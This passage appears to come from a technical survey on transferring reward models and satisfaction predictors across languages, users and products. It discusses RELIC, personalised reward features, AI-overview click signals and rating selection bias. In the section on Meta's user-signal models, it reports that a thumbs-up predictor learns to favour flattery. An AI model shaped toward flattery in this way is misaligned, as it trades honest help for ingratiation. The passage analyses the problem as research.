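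Almost none of a reward model's ability transfers to some languages. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested two Llama-based reward models on four Indian languages with little training data: Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. Accuracy was mostly close to 50%. One model scored a safe answer to a question about hot-wiring cars above an unsafe one in English and Hindi, but below it in Bodo. Bodo normally uses the same script as Hindi, so an unfamiliar script can't be the whole explanation.

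RELIC improves these scores by showing the reward model a few relevant examples before each response, without changing the reward model itself. A second model, the retriever, learns to choose the examples as follows:

1. For a language such as Bodo, the method finds better-resourced Indian languages whose text has similar embeddings, and collects responses in them that carry a good or bad label.
2. For each labelled Bodo response, it finds the 25 most similar good examples and the 25 most similar bad ones, and forms every possible pair of one good and one bad example.
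3. It puts each pair in front of the Bodo prompt and has the reward model score the Bodo response.
4. The best pair is the one that gives a good response the highest score, or a bad response the lowest. The retriever learns to rank that pair first.

The table shows accuracy averaged over both reward models and three datasets of translated preferences.

| Language | No examples | With RELIC |
|---|---|---|
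| Bodo | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| Santali | 52.0% | 64.9% |
| Manipuri | 51.2% | 62.8% |
| Odia | 54.9% | 68.7% |

Accuracy depends heavily on which examples are used. Random examples gave an average accuracy of 51.7%, slightly worse than using none. In a separate test on safety preferences, a retriever that searched only for useful examples in the target language reached 57.8%. Adding either the good-and-bad pairs or the related languages raised this to about 64%, and adding both raised it to 68.1%.

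An accuracy of 63% to 69% is much better than guessing, but too low to trust individual comparisons. The retriever also needs some labelled responses in the target language, so the gain doesn't come from English preferences alone. Ghosal and colleagues reduce the labelling needed by using a good or bad label for each response instead of people's choices between two responses.

### Translating responses before scoring

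An alternative is to translate everything into English, where the reward model is strongest. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, using an implicit reward model taken from a version of Llama 3 8B trained on English preferences. They compared three ways of scoring the same kind of response and checked the rankings against GPT-4o's on 100 pairs per language.

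| What the model scores | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated response with English prompt | 46% | 47% | 46% | 48% |
| Original response with original prompt | 56% | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| Original response with English prompt | 61% | 62% | 67% | 69% |

Translating the responses made the reward model no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues then used each method to choose training data for the chatbot. Scoring translated responses lowered the chatbot's results in every language except English, while scoring untranslated responses with an English prompt gave the largest improvement in every language. Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorts the meaning of the responses.

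This is evidence against one way of translating, and a better translator might do well. The chatbot, a small model by current standards, translated its own responses. Implicit reward models are also a poor choice for this job because they depend heavily on exact wording, as the earlier paraphrase experiments showed. An explicit reward model might do much better. The most accurate method also had an advantage, because it was tested on pairs made up of the responses it had itself scored highest and lowest.

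Even a perfect translator would remove some things that affect satisfaction. A stilted Hindi answer may become a fluent English one, and an answer in the wrong language would look normal once translated.

### English replies to Hindi prompts

Meta encountered the wrong-language problem in its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that the chatbots sometimes answered Hindi messages in English or added unrequested English translations. They found that the reward model was biased towards English responses to Hindi prompts.

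A reward model can favor English over Hindi even if it ranks Hindi responses perfectly against each other. If it scores every Hindi response one point too low, a Hindi response must be more than a point better than an English one to outscore it. Training on these scores would teach the chatbot to switch to English.

Meta collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model and trained the chatbot on examples curated from its failures in live use. On a deliberately hard test set, language mismatches fell from 75% to 1.5% and unrequested translations from 64.4% to 1.1%. Nie and colleagues do not separate the effects of the two fixes, so the new preference pairs may not have been enough on their own. The 75% also does not estimate how often ordinary Hindi users received English replies.

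The bias doesn't affect every reward model or language. When Zhang and colleagues compared responses across seven European languages, their reward model did not systematically favor English. But the ordinary translated tests in M-RewardBench would not reveal the bias, because both responses in each pair are in the same language. A developer can easily test for it by pairing good Hindi answers with their English translations and checking which the reward model scores higher.

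### What translated benchmarks leave out

A translated benchmark changes the text but keeps the original preference labels. It therefore measures how well a predictor handles covariate shift and assumes there is no concept shift. If Hindi speakers prefer a different answer from the one English-speaking annotators chose, the benchmark marks a predictor wrong for predicting the Hindi speakers' preference.

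Suppose the company with the Hindi coding assistant finds a reward model that scores 90% on a translated benchmark, but its developers would reverse 20% of the benchmark's labels. If the reversals are unrelated to the model's mistakes, the model agrees with the developers only 74% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2$). A second model that always agreed with the developers would score only 80% on the benchmark, so the company would choose the first.

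Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to check a sample of their translated pairs. At first, the speakers agreed with the original labels on 84% of pairs in Hindi, 87% in Indonesian and 80% in Spanish. After the researchers filtered and refined the data, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. Most disagreements were about safety questions, where some speakers preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated these mostly as annotation errors and discussed them with the speakers before settling the labels.

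That is a sensible way to check whether a translated safety test still measures safety. It is much weaker evidence that speakers of different languages want the same things, because the researchers had already decided which answer should count as better. They also removed prompts about English-specific concepts that were hard to translate, and the benchmark contains no questions that only Hindi or Indonesian speakers would think to ask. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that the preference was reversed in another language in some cases, and that the benchmark does not test cultural preferences.

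Judgments that people make in the original language avoid this problem, and some of the evidence for transfer rests on them. Wu and colleagues trained and tested their reward models on such judgments of summaries and conversations, and native or advanced speakers judged some of the final responses. The reported improvements are therefore better evidence about real preferences than a high score on a translated benchmark. However, the human judges covered only some of the language pairs, with 100 to 250 comparisons for each.

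In another comparison, Yang and colleagues tested a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, whose users write in many languages. It agreed with GPT-4o on 65% of English pairs and 61% to 63% of pairs in the four other languages. The small gap is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the reward model agreed with speakers of these languages, because the test labels came from GPT-4o.

Natively collected ratings can also make transfer look easier than it would be for satisfaction. People in most countries probably agree that a summary should be clear and accurate, but may disagree more about how blunt or formal a chatbot should be. Wu and colleagues expect worse transfer on tasks that depend on culture, and their study included only fairly well-resourced languages.

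## Moving a predictor to different users

Even people who speak the same language can rate the same answer differently, because they want different things or because they use the rating scale differently. Novices and experienced users, whose mix in one population caused trouble for PARADISE, probably differ in both ways. But a product should give people different answers only if they want different things.

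### Equal satisfaction, unequal ratings

Suppose two groups of users, A and B, try the same chatbot. In each group, 40% are delighted, 40% are content and 20% are disappointed, but users in group B avoid the top of the five-point rating scale.

| | Delighted (40%) | Content (40%) | Disappointed (20%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's rating | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Group B's rating | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |

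A predictor trained on group A would overestimate group B's average rating by 0.4, even though it would correctly estimate how satisfied group B is. Retraining it on group B's ratings would fix the predicted ratings, but a dashboard would then show group B as less satisfied than group A.

You can't detect this mistake from the ratings. Group B would give the same 80% fours and 20% twos if it used the scale exactly as group A does but was harder to delight, with 80% of its users content and 20% disappointed.

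Psychologists study this problem under the name measurement invariance. A score is invariant between two groups if people with the same underlying satisfaction give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Testing for it takes several questions about the same thing, such as whether users are satisfied, whether the system solved their problem and whether they would use it again. The usual model of user $i$'s answer to question $j$ in group $g$ is

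$$x_{ij} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_i + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where $\eta_i$ is the user's satisfaction, $\lambda_{jg}$ is how strongly the answer rises with satisfaction, $\tau_{jg}$ is the expected answer at a fixed reference level of satisfaction, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Researchers test three conditions in order:

1. Configural invariance: the same questions reflect satisfaction in both groups.
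2. Metric invariance: each $\lambda$ is also equal across groups, so a given difference in satisfaction changes the answers by the same amount.
3. Scalar invariance: each $\tau$ is equal too. Only then do equal average answers imply equal average satisfaction.

The test can detect when group B avoids the top of the scale only on the star rating, because that question will be out of line with the others. It can miss a group B that marks every question down by a similar amount, since those answers look just like a less satisfied group's. One remedy is to have both groups rate the same few conversations, some plainly good and some plainly bad. The test compares answers across questions, so it can't be used in a product that collects only a star rating.

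Surveys on other subjects have found that people in different countries use rating scales differently. For example, students in Japan and Taiwan tended to choose the middle of a scale more often than American students, who chose the ends more often. It is unclear how large such differences are for chatbot ratings.

Ratings of chatbots vary with users' backgrounds. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a survey in which ChatGPT averaged 4.16 out of 5 among 100 people who had started with it, and 2.82 among 39 who had used a rival first. The second group may like ChatGPT less or have stricter standards for a 5, and one rating per person is not enough to distinguish these explanations. The sample was also small and came largely from technology forums.

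Choices between two responses avoid differences in scale use, but they still reflect differences in what people want.

### Pooled preferences and the majority

Most reward models are trained on many people's pooled choices, without data on who made each one. Suppose 80% of the people in the training data prefer a detailed answer and 20% prefer a brief one. Bradley–Terry training then scores the detailed answer higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. This gap correctly reflects the 80% share, but a product that shows the top-scoring answer will always show the detailed one. If the product moves to a market where the shares are reversed, the predictor's accuracy on this pair falls from 80% to 20%.

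Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give an example where 51% of users prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A system that can't tell the users apart can satisfy at most 51% of them, but it could satisfy everyone if it knew each user's preference.

This assumes that each user has a firm preference. Let $p_h$ be the probability that user $h$ chooses the first response. The best achievable success rates are

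$$\text{user unknown: } \max\big(\mathbb{E}[p_h],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[p_h]\big) \qquad \text{user known: } \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p_h,\, 1-p_h)\big]$$

If each user always picks the same response, every $p_h$ is 0 or 1, and knowing the user raises prediction accuracy from 51% to 100%. If every user is nearly indifferent and picks the first response 51% of the time, knowing the user adds nothing. The pooled data look the same in both cases, so disagreement between people does not by itself show that a personal predictor would help.

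### How much people disagree

PRISM is a collection of 8,011 conversations between 21 AI models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked participants to rate each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. They acknowledge that these scores are less comparable between people than rankings are, so they ranked the AI models by counting how often people rated one above another.

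The rankings varied by region. Llama-7b fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7b rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because even random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings. People also chose their own topics, which may have contributed, but differences remained when people from different backgrounds asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists.

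No model suited most people. When the most popular model in the US sample appeared with three others chosen at random, people rated it highest only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Average satisfaction can also rise while some groups become worse off. Picking a model from the ratings of 100 white Americans worked slightly better for the US sample as a whole than using a representative sample of 100 Americans, but it left non-white participants worse off.

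PRISM covers only English speakers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in their own languages, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses written to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Most people's choices averaged near the middle, but every country had a substantial share of people on each side. Some of this spread may be chance, since each person's score on a value dimension came from only about seven prompts.

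Twenty-one AI models then answered the same prompts. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores. This limits what a reward model can learn from people's choices. If a grieving person wants a religious response but all four candidates are secular, the model can't learn that preference from their choice, and collecting more choices among similar candidates won't help.

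Zhang and colleagues found that asking one model to write four responses with diverse values made such preferences much easier to learn. A response with traditional values appeared in 15% of sets of four ordinary responses and 60% of the diverse sets. They also had GPT-4o choose responses according to a given value, then fine-tuned models on its choices. Models trained on choices between ordinary responses barely moved towards that value, while those trained on the diverse sets reflected it better than the original model about 70% to 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

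### A few numbers per user

Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a reward model that needs only a short list of numbers for each user. It scores a response $y$ to prompt $x$ for user $h$ as

$$r_h(x,y) = w_h \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

The features $\phi$ are properties of the response that may matter to people. The model learns them once from the choices of many people, each identified only by an anonymous label. The weights $w_h$ record how much one user likes or dislikes each feature. For a new user, the features stay fixed and a small logistic regression fits only the weights. With 32 features, it fits 32 numbers per user.

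Given ten choices from each of 500 new users, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance with the same examples. Fitting personal weights to an ordinary reward model's features was no better than using that model unchanged. The features apparently have to come from training that distinguishes between users.

These users were simulated, however. Each one liked or disliked 13 measurable properties, such as a response's length or its number of adverbs, and chose between responses by adding up those likes and dislikes, which is exactly the kind of preference the model assumes. In a more realistic test, public reward models stood in for users, and the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases after 50 choices. But the researchers had removed examples on which the reward models mostly agreed, which favours personal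 models.

Their theory also has a practical implication for collecting data. With $m$ people making $n$ choices each, the main term in their error bound grows with the square root of

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)$$

where the two $V$ terms are the variation in the model's error within and between people. More choices per person reduce only the first term, while more people reduce both. A fixed labelling budget for the shared features is therefore best spread over many people, even though fitting a particular user's weights still takes several choices from that user.

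### Memory of a user's past ratings

The evaluator that Wang and colleagues built adapts to real people and predicts ratings instead of choices. It uses an existing language model, Qwen3-8B, with no further training. For each user, the model compares responses rated 3 with those rated 4, and 4s with 5s, summarises what made the difference, and uses this summary to score new responses. A final step adjusts the scores to the user's own scale, either by matching the distribution of their past ratings or by shifting the scores to match their past average.

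The data came from 115 Chinese speakers who planned recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study with an AI assistant. Each rated about 70 responses on average. The researchers tested the evaluator on one type of task at a time, using the same person's ratings from the other types. Every test user had past ratings, so the results do not show how the method would work for someone new.

| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | F-score for dissatisfied turns |
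|---|---|---|
| Best judge without user history, by each measure | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Copying the user's rating of a similar earlier turn | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| User memory with adjusted scores | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Copying an old rating achieves most of the gain in correlation. These correlations pool all users, so a method can do well by identifying which users tend to give high ratings, even if it can't identify which responses a given user liked. The memory is more clearly useful for finding turns where users were dissatisfied. About 16% of turns in the full dataset were rated 3 or lower, so flagging every turn would give an F-score of about 0.27, which is better than copying old ratings but well below the memory-based evaluator.

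Adjusting predictions to match a user's past average can hide a drop in satisfaction when the predictor moves to a new product. Suppose a user gave the old product an average of 4.2 but would give the new one 3.2 because it is worse. The adjustment would bring the predictions back to about 4.2. When comparing AI models, Wang and colleagues instead calculate the adjustment from a reference set of turns and apply it to every model, so a worse model can still get a lower average.

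### A null result on real choices

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested whether personal weights help predict real people's choices. They split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part, then measured accuracy with and without the personal part.

The Community Alignment test included 200 people with a median of 225 response pairs each. The shared part of the predictor raised accuracy to 67%, from 64% for an existing reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Limiting the test to people with at least 200 pairs made no difference.

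They also fitted the shared part on 140 people and adapted it to 60 others. The existing reward model scored 63.8% on these new users.

| Pairs from the new user | Shared part only | With personal part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adapting to the individual never helped. With few pairs it seemed to make predictions slightly worse, probably because the personal weights were fitting noise.

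The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. On simulated people with conflicting tastes, predictions from a person's own weights were right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for one shared set. When the researchers planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

The study also casts doubt on some earlier evidence for personal weights. LoRe, a 2025 method that Barreto and colleagues say has the same architecture as theirs, had a bug in its released code. The code stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. Fixing the bug lowered accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

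### Predicting preferences without a profile

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question comes with a list of points the user wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered these points and another that avoided them, and the reward model has to pick the response that covered them.

The researchers report that reward models get 70% to 75% right without any information about the user, but only the better models scored this well. Accuracy for the 17 general-purpose models ranged from 48.5% to 75.9%, depending on the model and the subject. The researchers attribute the better scores to an overlap between what individual users want and what is generally good practice. For example, one user with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, which most people would consider sensible.

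General quality may also explain part of the result. The researchers intended the two responses to differ only in how well they suited the user, but annotators rated the preferred ones 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6. Simple classifiers that used only function words, or only features such as length and punctuation, were right 61% to 65% of the time. Paraphrasing the responses barely changed the reward models' accuracy, so that accuracy probably doesn't depend mainly on specific wording.

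When Gemini 3 Flash was given the list of points, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap of more than 20 percentage points reflects personal preferences. But the list was also used to create the pairs, and the users never chose between the responses themselves. The result therefore shows that a reward model needs to know what a user asked for when the benchmark uses those requests to define the right answer. It doesn't measure how often real users would disagree about two ordinary responses.

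General reward models became less accurate when given users' raw histories as input. When a separate model first turned each history into a list of the user's likely wishes, accuracy returned to its original level and often exceeded it.

### Shared preferences, noisy choices or too few ratings

The positive results for user memory and the null result for personal weights may be compatible. User memory predicts ratings, so information about how a person uses the scale can improve its predictions. Personal weights predict choices, which scale use doesn't affect. The results suggest that personal data is more dependable for adjusting for scale use than for modelling individual tastes.

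Some evidence suggests that people mostly want the same things. The shared part that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to 140 people improved accuracy about as much for 60 new people as for the original 140. However, a shared part fitted to PRISM scored only 60% on Community Alignment, compared with 64% for the existing reward model and 71% for one fitted to Community Alignment itself. The datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their people, so this is not a clean test of new users, but it does show that preferences shared within one dataset do not always carry over to another.

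Noise in people's choices could explain much of the remaining error. If people made the same choice only 70% of the time when asked again, and were equally consistent on every pair, even a perfect personal predictor would be right only about 82% of the time. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, which can be used to measure disagreement between people but not how often the same person would change their answer.

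A shortage of ratings is a weaker explanation for the null result. The method recovered strong planted preferences from as few as 15 pairs per person, and real users with more than 200 pairs still showed no gain. Weak preferences could still need more data, especially because one choice among four responses can produce several pairs.

The reward model may also have already discarded the relevant information. Eldagla and colleagues used fixed internal representations from a reward model trained without distinguishing users, and ordinary features of this kind also failed in the Google DeepMind experiments. The planted preferences don't rule this out, because Eldagla and colleagues built them from directions in those same representations. They also used only the English part of Community Alignment, which left out many of the people whose preferences might differ most. They acknowledge that their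 results don't rule out weaker preferences, or ones that the representations encode differently.

A company could test whether personal weights are worth trying by asking a few dozen users to pick the response they prefer in each of 50 pairs, then repeat the task with the same pairs a few weeks later. If people match their own earlier choices much more often than they match other people's, they have stable individual preferences for a predictor to learn. If the two rates are about the same, more data per user is unlikely to help.

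## User behaviour that means different things in different products

Ratings and repeated choices are expensive to collect, so many companies estimate satisfaction from signals such as clicks, thumbs-ups and time spent on a page. These signals are prone to concept shift because the same behaviour can follow a good answer in one product and a bad answer in another.

*Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Awadallah and colleagues, 2014) describes a popular rule in web search that counts a click as satisfying if the user stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. The rule is based on the idea that people spend longer on pages that help them. But reading time also depends on the page, the task and the reader, so the rule is crude even in ordinary search.

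Many search engines now show an AI overview, a generated summary that answers the query, above the ordinary results. A long click below an overview is ambiguous, as Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*. The user may want something the overview left out, or the overview may have made them curious about a related topic.

Suppose an overview satisfies 70 of 100 users. If 10% of the satisfied users and 40% of the dissatisfied ones click a result and read it for a minute, there are 19 long clicks, 7 of them (37%) from satisfied users. Of the 81 users who don't click, 63 (78%) are satisfied. A predictor that treats long clicks as a sign of satisfaction would rank these two groups in the wrong order.

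Part of the problem is that the company now wants to predict satisfaction with the overview, while the 30-second rule estimates satisfaction with the clicked page. A user who clicks because the overview failed may still be happy with that page and with the search as a whole.

### Searches that end without a click

*Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li and Tokuda, 2009) uses the term "good abandonment" for a search in which the results page itself answers the question, so the user has no need to click. AI overviews probably make this more common. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits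 to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the query and each person's habits, but the data are observational and can't show that overviews caused the differences.

A predictor that treats clicks as success would score the pages with overviews lower. Browsing records alone can't show whether the people who left had found their answer or given up.

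Microsoft addressed this by having trained judges watch recordings of search sessions. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) report that 53.2% of the queries without a click succeeded, while 6.5% of those with a click failed. The sample deliberately included extra sessions of difficult kinds, so these are not the rates in ordinary traffic. On queries without a click, an older rule had a balanced accuracy (another name for UAR) of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. A new model that combines time on the page, scrolling and signs of struggle in the next query reached 0.68. The judges inferred success from much of the same behaviour that the model uses, so the model might match users' own ratings less well.

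The new model also seems more reliable for some product changes than for others. Hwang and colleagues compared its estimates with changes in the number of sessions per user in 12 live experiments. The two measures agreed in six of the seven experiments that changed the ranking or presentation of results, and the seventh was inconclusive. In the five experiments with other changes, they agreed in one and disagreed in one. Twelve experiments are too few for firm conclusions, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a new interface can change how far people scroll without changing how satisfied they are.

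### Testing the old rules on AI overviews

Wang and colleagues tested satisfaction predictors against users' 1-to-5 ratings of AI overviews. Their larger dataset has 6,589 rated queries from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, which showed a short questionnaire below the overview. A laboratory study added 554 queries from 31 people. Both datasets record how long the overview and results were on screen, which results the user clicked, how long they spent on each, and what they searched for next.

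The table compares five methods. Two of them apply fixed rules from ordinary search, one based on clicks and reworded queries and the other on dwell time. The researchers also gave both rules an LLM's score of the overview's quality. The error is the average gap, in points, between predicted and actual ratings.

| Method | Correlation, search engine | Error, search engine | Correlation, laboratory | Error, laboratory |
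|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click and rewording rule | 0.18 | 1.45 | 0.23 | 1.08 |
| Dwell-time rule | 0.29 | 1.33 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| LLM judge without behaviour (G-Eval-Sat) | 0.37 | 1.43 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| Random forest trained on overview ratings | 0.41 | 1.26 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| STaRS, the proposed method | 0.46 | 1.08 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

Both fixed rules had lower correlations than an LLM judge that ignored behaviour, so the old interpretations of behaviour probably made predictions worse. The result is less clear for average error, where the dwell-time rule beat the judge on the search engine data. A method designed for ChatGPT-like systems, which counts all user behaviour against satisfaction, reached a correlation of 0.33 on both datasets.

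The random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, used similar signals and the same kind of quality score, but learned from ratings of overviews what the signals meant. It did much better than the fixed rules on the search engine data, where it had 5,271 training queries. On the laboratory data, with fewer than 450 training queries at a time, it did no better than the judge. Relearning what behaviour means may therefore take more than a few hundred ratings.

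The study did not test the fixed rules on ordinary search pages, so it does not measure how much accuracy they lost when applied elsewhere. Their accuracy may have been low on those pages too.

### Interpreting each signal in context

STaRS uses an LLM to classify the signals one at a time as suggesting satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, based on the query, the overview and the text of any result the user saw or clicked. The LLM then combines these classifications into a rating.

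One user searched for "Conference poster layout", viewed the overview for 42.6 seconds, and then searched for a two-column poster and colour scheme. STaRS attributed the long viewing time to the overview being too wordy, and the new search to the user having adopted the layout the overview suggested. A version with less detailed training attributed the viewing time to the overview being comprehensive, and the new search to the overview having missed what the user wanted. The user had ticked "Too Verbose" but not "Not What I Wanted".

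Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which ones helped, using an LLM with no special training for the task. The table shows the resulting correlations with users' ratings.

| Version | Search engine | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| All information, one signal at a time | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| All information, rating predicted directly | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Without the text of results seen or clicked | 0.38 | 0.38 |
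| Without behaviour | 0.35 | 0.29 |

On the search engine data, user behaviour hardly helped when the LLM predicted a rating directly. Most of the gain came from interpreting each signal first. On the laboratory data, behaviour helped with or without this step.

A user may click through to a page and spend 40 seconds there because the overview failed or because it made them curious. The click looks the same in both cases, but the text of the overview and the page may show whether the page supplies something the overview lacked. Adding this text to the predictor's inputs turns part of the concept shift into covariate shift.

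For the search engine data, the researchers also trained a smaller LLM by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for accurate ratings and for interpreting influential signals the way a stronger LLM had. Training raised its correlation from 0.27 to 0.46, the figure in the first table. Its ratings were still off by more than a point on average, and its interpretations matched at least one of the user's stated reasons in only half of the test queries.

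### Four faults in Meta's models of user signals

CharacterFlywheel is the system Meta uses to develop its character chatbots, which people talk to mainly for entertainment and company. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several user signals, including thumbs-ups, heart reactions and whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. They found four faults that made these models unsuitable as a direct reward for training the chatbots.

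Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and react only to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scores wordy answers higher than clarifying questions, even if the question made a good answer possible.

Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of conversations, where people and chatbots exchange thanks and good wishes. A model trained on thumbs-ups learns to favour flattery. A successful session with a coding assistant may end without a goodbye, so friendly goodbyes would be of little use for finding satisfied users there.

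The ratio of positive to negative labels varies between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict the labels fairly well by recognising the activity. This shortcut reversed the rankings in the earlier two-product example.

Finally, the user's earlier mood affects the score. A user who has been cheerful for several turns may react well to the next message whatever it contains, so the model gives the earlier turns too much weight relative to the latest response.

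Differences in activity and earlier mood mostly distort comparisons between conversations or products, because two candidate replies to the same message share both. Late feedback and friendly endings can distort the choice between the replies.

Nie and colleagues do not report how much each fault reduces accuracy. In a small study, the models for thumbs-ups and continued conversation largely agreed with Meta's main reward model, which is trained on annotators' choices, about which chatbot versions were better. That reward model has the related fault of giving systematically lower scores to longer conversations, so when Meta selected the prompts with the lowest average scores, role-play and romantic prompts appeared four times as often as they should have.

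### When a longer conversation is a bad sign

Meta treats a user continuing a conversation as a sign that the response was engaging and satisfying. In other products, people may continue because they still don't have what they need. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports that conversations with Google's internal coding assistant averaged about 10 turns when developers expressed negative feelings, compared with about 6 for positive conversations and 4 for neutral ones.

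The relationship between conversation length and user rating also varies by task within one product. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) analysed about 2,100 conversations with an AI assistant, each rated from 1 to 5 by the user. The table shows how the rating changed with each additional turn.

| Task | Conversations | Change in rating per turn |
|---|---|---|
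| Information seeking | 142 | −0.12 |
| Troubleshooting | 411 | −0.11 |
| Casual conversation | 326 | −0.09 |
| Learning | 646 | −0.09 |
| Accessibility support | 417 | −0.07 |
| Creative work | 176 | No significant link |

A small sample is probably not the only reason that creative conversations showed no link between length and ratings, since there were more of them than information-seeking ones. Creative users may enjoy trying several ideas, while someone with a broken device wants the conversation to end. Still, failing to find a link in one task does not prove that the tasks differ, and longer conversations don't necessarily cause lower ratings.

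The result for casual conversation seems to conflict with Meta's interpretation of continued chatting. But the participants were chatting for a data collection study, which may differ from choosing to chat with a favourite character. The number of turns in a conversation also differs from whether a user replies to a particular message. A company that moves a predictor from a character chatbot to a general assistant should at least check whether continued chatting still goes with higher ratings.

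Other predictors of satisfaction also changed with the task. In troubleshooting, ratings depended on how far the conversation drifted from the user's goal, while in creative work they depended more on how the user's prompts developed.

Gooding and Grefenstette also built a predictor that uses only timing, length and how similar the messages are in meaning. It correctly identified the higher-rated of two conversations 68.2% of the time, close to the 70.0% for an LLM that read the full text. It was more accurate than the LLM for creative work (74.4% versus 67.5%) but less accurate for accessibility support (70.6% versus 75.1%). Combining the two raised overall accuracy to 80.2%. Gooding and Grefenstette tested these predictors on new users but did not hold out whole tasks, so the results don't show how well the predictors would transfer to an unfamiliar task.

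### Who leaves a signal

Nam and colleagues studied 372 developers over nine weeks, and only about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%) received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then used an LLM to classify the sentiment of the developers' messages. It labelled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive, more than 13 times as many turns as received a thumbs rating. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the LLM's labels were right 75% of the time.

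The developers expressed frustration much more often than praise, whereas Meta's users often left a thumbs-up at a friendly goodbye, so models trained on these two signals would learn from very different parts of the user experience. The choice of users also matters. Nam and colleagues included only developers who had made more than ten requests, which excluded trivial use but probably also some people who had tried the assistant and given up.

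The resulting bias is easy to calculate. For conversations of type $x$, let $a_1(x)$ be the probability that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and $a_0(x)$ the probability that a dissatisfied user does. If ratings are honest, the odds of satisfaction among people who rate are

$$\frac{P(\text{satisfied} \mid x, \text{rated})}{P(\text{dissatisfied} \mid x, \text{rated})} = \frac{a_1(x)}{a_0(x)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{satisfied} \mid x)}{P(\text{dissatisfied} \mid x)}$$

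Suppose two products each satisfy 80% of users. In the first, 1% of satisfied users and 0.5% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. In the second, these rates are reversed.

| Per 10,000 conversations | Positive ratings | Negative ratings | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First product | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Second product | 40 | 20 | 67% |

A predictor trained on the first product's ratings would predict 89% satisfaction for both products. Anyone who compared this with the second product's ratings would think its users were much less satisfied. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not help, because each product's figure would settle on the same wrong value.

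The predictor still ranks conversations correctly if $a_1/a_0$ is the same for every type of conversation. Meta's experience suggests that the ratio can vary, since satisfied users seem especially likely to react at a goodbye. If $a_1$ and $a_0$ are equal within each type of conversation, ratings are unbiased for that type, although some types may have very few ratings.

Counting silence as a negative, as Meta's models do, can add another bias. If only satisfied users give a thumbs-up, such a model estimates $P(\text{satisfied} \mid x) \times a_1(x)$, the probability that a user is satisfied and gives a thumbs-up. Moving the button into a menu could halve that probability without affecting satisfaction.

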